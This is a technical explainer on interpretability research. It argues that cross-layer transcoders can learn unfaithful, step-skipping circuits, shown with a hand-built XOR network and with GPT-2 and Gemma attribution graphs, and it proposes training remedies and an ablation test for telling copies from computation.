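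The decomposition only partly passed the test. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal, since an adversary could exploit faint noise in unused parts of the network and force researchers to list those parts too.

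The requirement also doesn't determine how to credit exact backups. If either of two parts is sufficient, at least one must be listed as important, but listing either one alone passes the test.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Nobody knows the true steps in a language model's computation, so we can't compare an explanation with them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* therefore starts with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false.

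The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. So $e + f$ is 1 when the first XOR is true, and $g + h$ is 1 when the second is. The second layer has one neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

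This is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four detect when an XOR is false and cancel what the first group would write. Together they form a lookup table that writes the intermediate values and the final answer directly from the inputs. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything, but their second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

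The lookup table can give the wrong answer when we intervene on $e$. On an input where $e$ and $g$ are both 1, $i$ is also 1. If we set $e$ to 0 before the second layer reads it, $i$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$ in the real network. The CLT's active features still write 1 for the answer, because they have already read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

Olah had hoped that transcoders would stay close to the model's actual computation, because each one has to predict the true state after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matches after each operation are probably running the same algorithm. The toy model shows that this constraint is weak for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The CLT reproduces the state after each layer but gets the connections between those states wrong, because a feature can predict a later layer's output without using the values that layer takes as input.

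The loss function encourages this because an active first-layer feature can write to the second layer for little extra penalty, while a second-layer feature would incur its own penalty.

### Signs of skipping in language models

If CLTs favour such shortcuts in real models, they should use more features in early layers than separate transcoders do. The researchers trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12–15 were active per token on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The separate transcoders, also trained jointly, had similar numbers across layers.

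One study of Gemma 2 2B compared attribution graphs from existing transcoders on memorised passages, ordinary sentences and prompts written for the study. With a separate transcoder for each layer, all layers contributed comparably to the most likely next token. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers.

The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the separate transcoders, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One group promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them at 0.7 times their normal strength changed the prediction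 to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

The CLT graph had no counterpart to these verb features. Its feature for "sell" drew mainly on features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or fire almost everywhere. A reader would conclude from the CLT graph that Gemma had simply memorised the text, but from the other graph that it used a general grammatical mechanism, with memorisation adding to it.

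The researchers describe this evidence as indirect. Because they don't know the steps Gemma actually takes, they can't rule out that it uses a lookup table and that the intermediate structure is an artifact of the separate transcoders. The steering result makes this less likely, because a direction that the CLT graph omits clearly affects the output. But reversing a feature is a stronger intervention than removing it, so the result doesn't show that the prediction normally depends on that direction. Correct merging of real copies would also explain the CLT's heavy reliance on early layers, since a merged feature belongs to the first layer at which the copy appears.

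### Possible remedies and an objection

The researchers suggest several changes to training, none of which they had tested systematically. One is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of the length of those vectors joined end to end. Writing to nine layers would then be penalized about nine times as much as writing to one, instead of three times. They consider this the most promising experiment. However, in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

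Another remedy is to let each feature write to only a few neighbouring layers. In a model with 80 layers, allowing five layers per feature would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to fewer than 400. A feature could still skip a step within its window, but it couldn't jump across most of the model. Training could also penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers, though this might force features into a layer that does little. It would be more direct to reward features that track the real neurons at their own layer, much as Olah's penalty rewards matching derivatives.

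A critic could object that an account's unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The CLT in the toy model is right on all 16 inputs, and a single layer could compute the same function. On this view, a convincing demonstration would show that the CLT's output diverges from the network's on inputs other than +1 and −1.

The usual reply is that two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. One might multiply by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. If we only want to predict the answer, the objection succeeds, because the difference in method doesn't affect the prediction. But researchers also use circuits to decide which part of a model to edit or monitor, and for that the steps matter. A researcher who trusted the CLT would wrongly expect the answer to stay the same when $e$ is blocked. An intervention gives later layers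 a new input, so wrong predictions about interventions are a practical failure even when the model and its explanation agree on every prompt.

### Keeping copies or merging them

CLTs let one early feature write to many later layers. This was meant to solve the problem of repeated features, but it also allows CLTs to skip steps. From the CLT alone, a researcher may be unable to tell whether an early feature really lasts through the next ten layers or the CLT has jumped over the computation in between.

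Researchers who keep the copies list several contributors with the same meaning, and they may overcount the causes or give each too little credit. If they merge the copies, they may erase a step where the model computed something. The chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that disappeared from the CLT graph of Ameisen and colleagues may have been such a step.

Missing an intermediate feature is a more serious mistake than listing redundant contributors. Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity, and considers that a lack of simplicity mostly makes understanding take more work. A reader can combine two redundant contributors later, but can't recover an intermediate feature that the dictionary never learned. This favours keeping the copies during training and grouping them afterwards, even though grouping takes extra work and involves subjective choices. A merged dictionary is still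 useful for finding candidate circuits, as long as the researcher checks for missing steps.

### Telling a copy from a computation

Removing an early feature shows whether a later one depends on it, but not how. A researcher can find out how by removing the feature twice, first with the outputs of all the blocks in between fixed at their original values, and then with those outputs recomputed after the removal.

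Suppose the early feature writes a direction with strength 2. The residual stream may carry it to the target unchanged, or later blocks may add to it or convert it into something else:

| What the later blocks do | Target's original input | Drop with blocks fixed | Drop when blocks respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Read the direction and write more of it | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
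| Write the same direction using other information | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Convert it into a different feature that the target reads | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

In the top row, the later features are passive copies, so merging them loses nothing. Both middle rows involve new writing, but it depends on the early feature in only one of them. In the bottom row, the early feature has no direct effect on the target, so a single merged feature would hide the conversion.

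*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* recommends a similar test, breaking the link between two layers without disabling either. If the layers add to the same feature independently, the behaviour should survive. If the later layer uses a value that the earlier one computed, the behaviour should fail, as it does in the XOR network. Switching off a neuron in the later layer can't distinguish these cases, because it removes that neuron's output in both.

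This test alone would treat amplification as a separate step, since a block has to read a direction before it can strengthen it. Comparing the directions the later block reads and writes helps distinguish amplification from new computation. If they are nearly the same, the block is amplifying a feature, and a merged entry is a reasonable summary as long as the researcher lists the blocks involved. If they are largely perpendicular, the block has probably computed something new. When a direction turns gradually, the researcher needs evidence about how the early and late versions each affect other features.

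Real measurements will be less tidy than the table. Other components may compensate for the removal and reduce the drop in the last column. The test must let attention patterns respond along with the blocks, or it will miss features that work by directing attention. The result may also vary by input, since Laptev and colleagues' findings suggest that a model can carry a feature forward on one token and reinforce it on another. If a dictionary fixes during training which features to merge, even a merge that is right for most inputs will sometimes hide a step.
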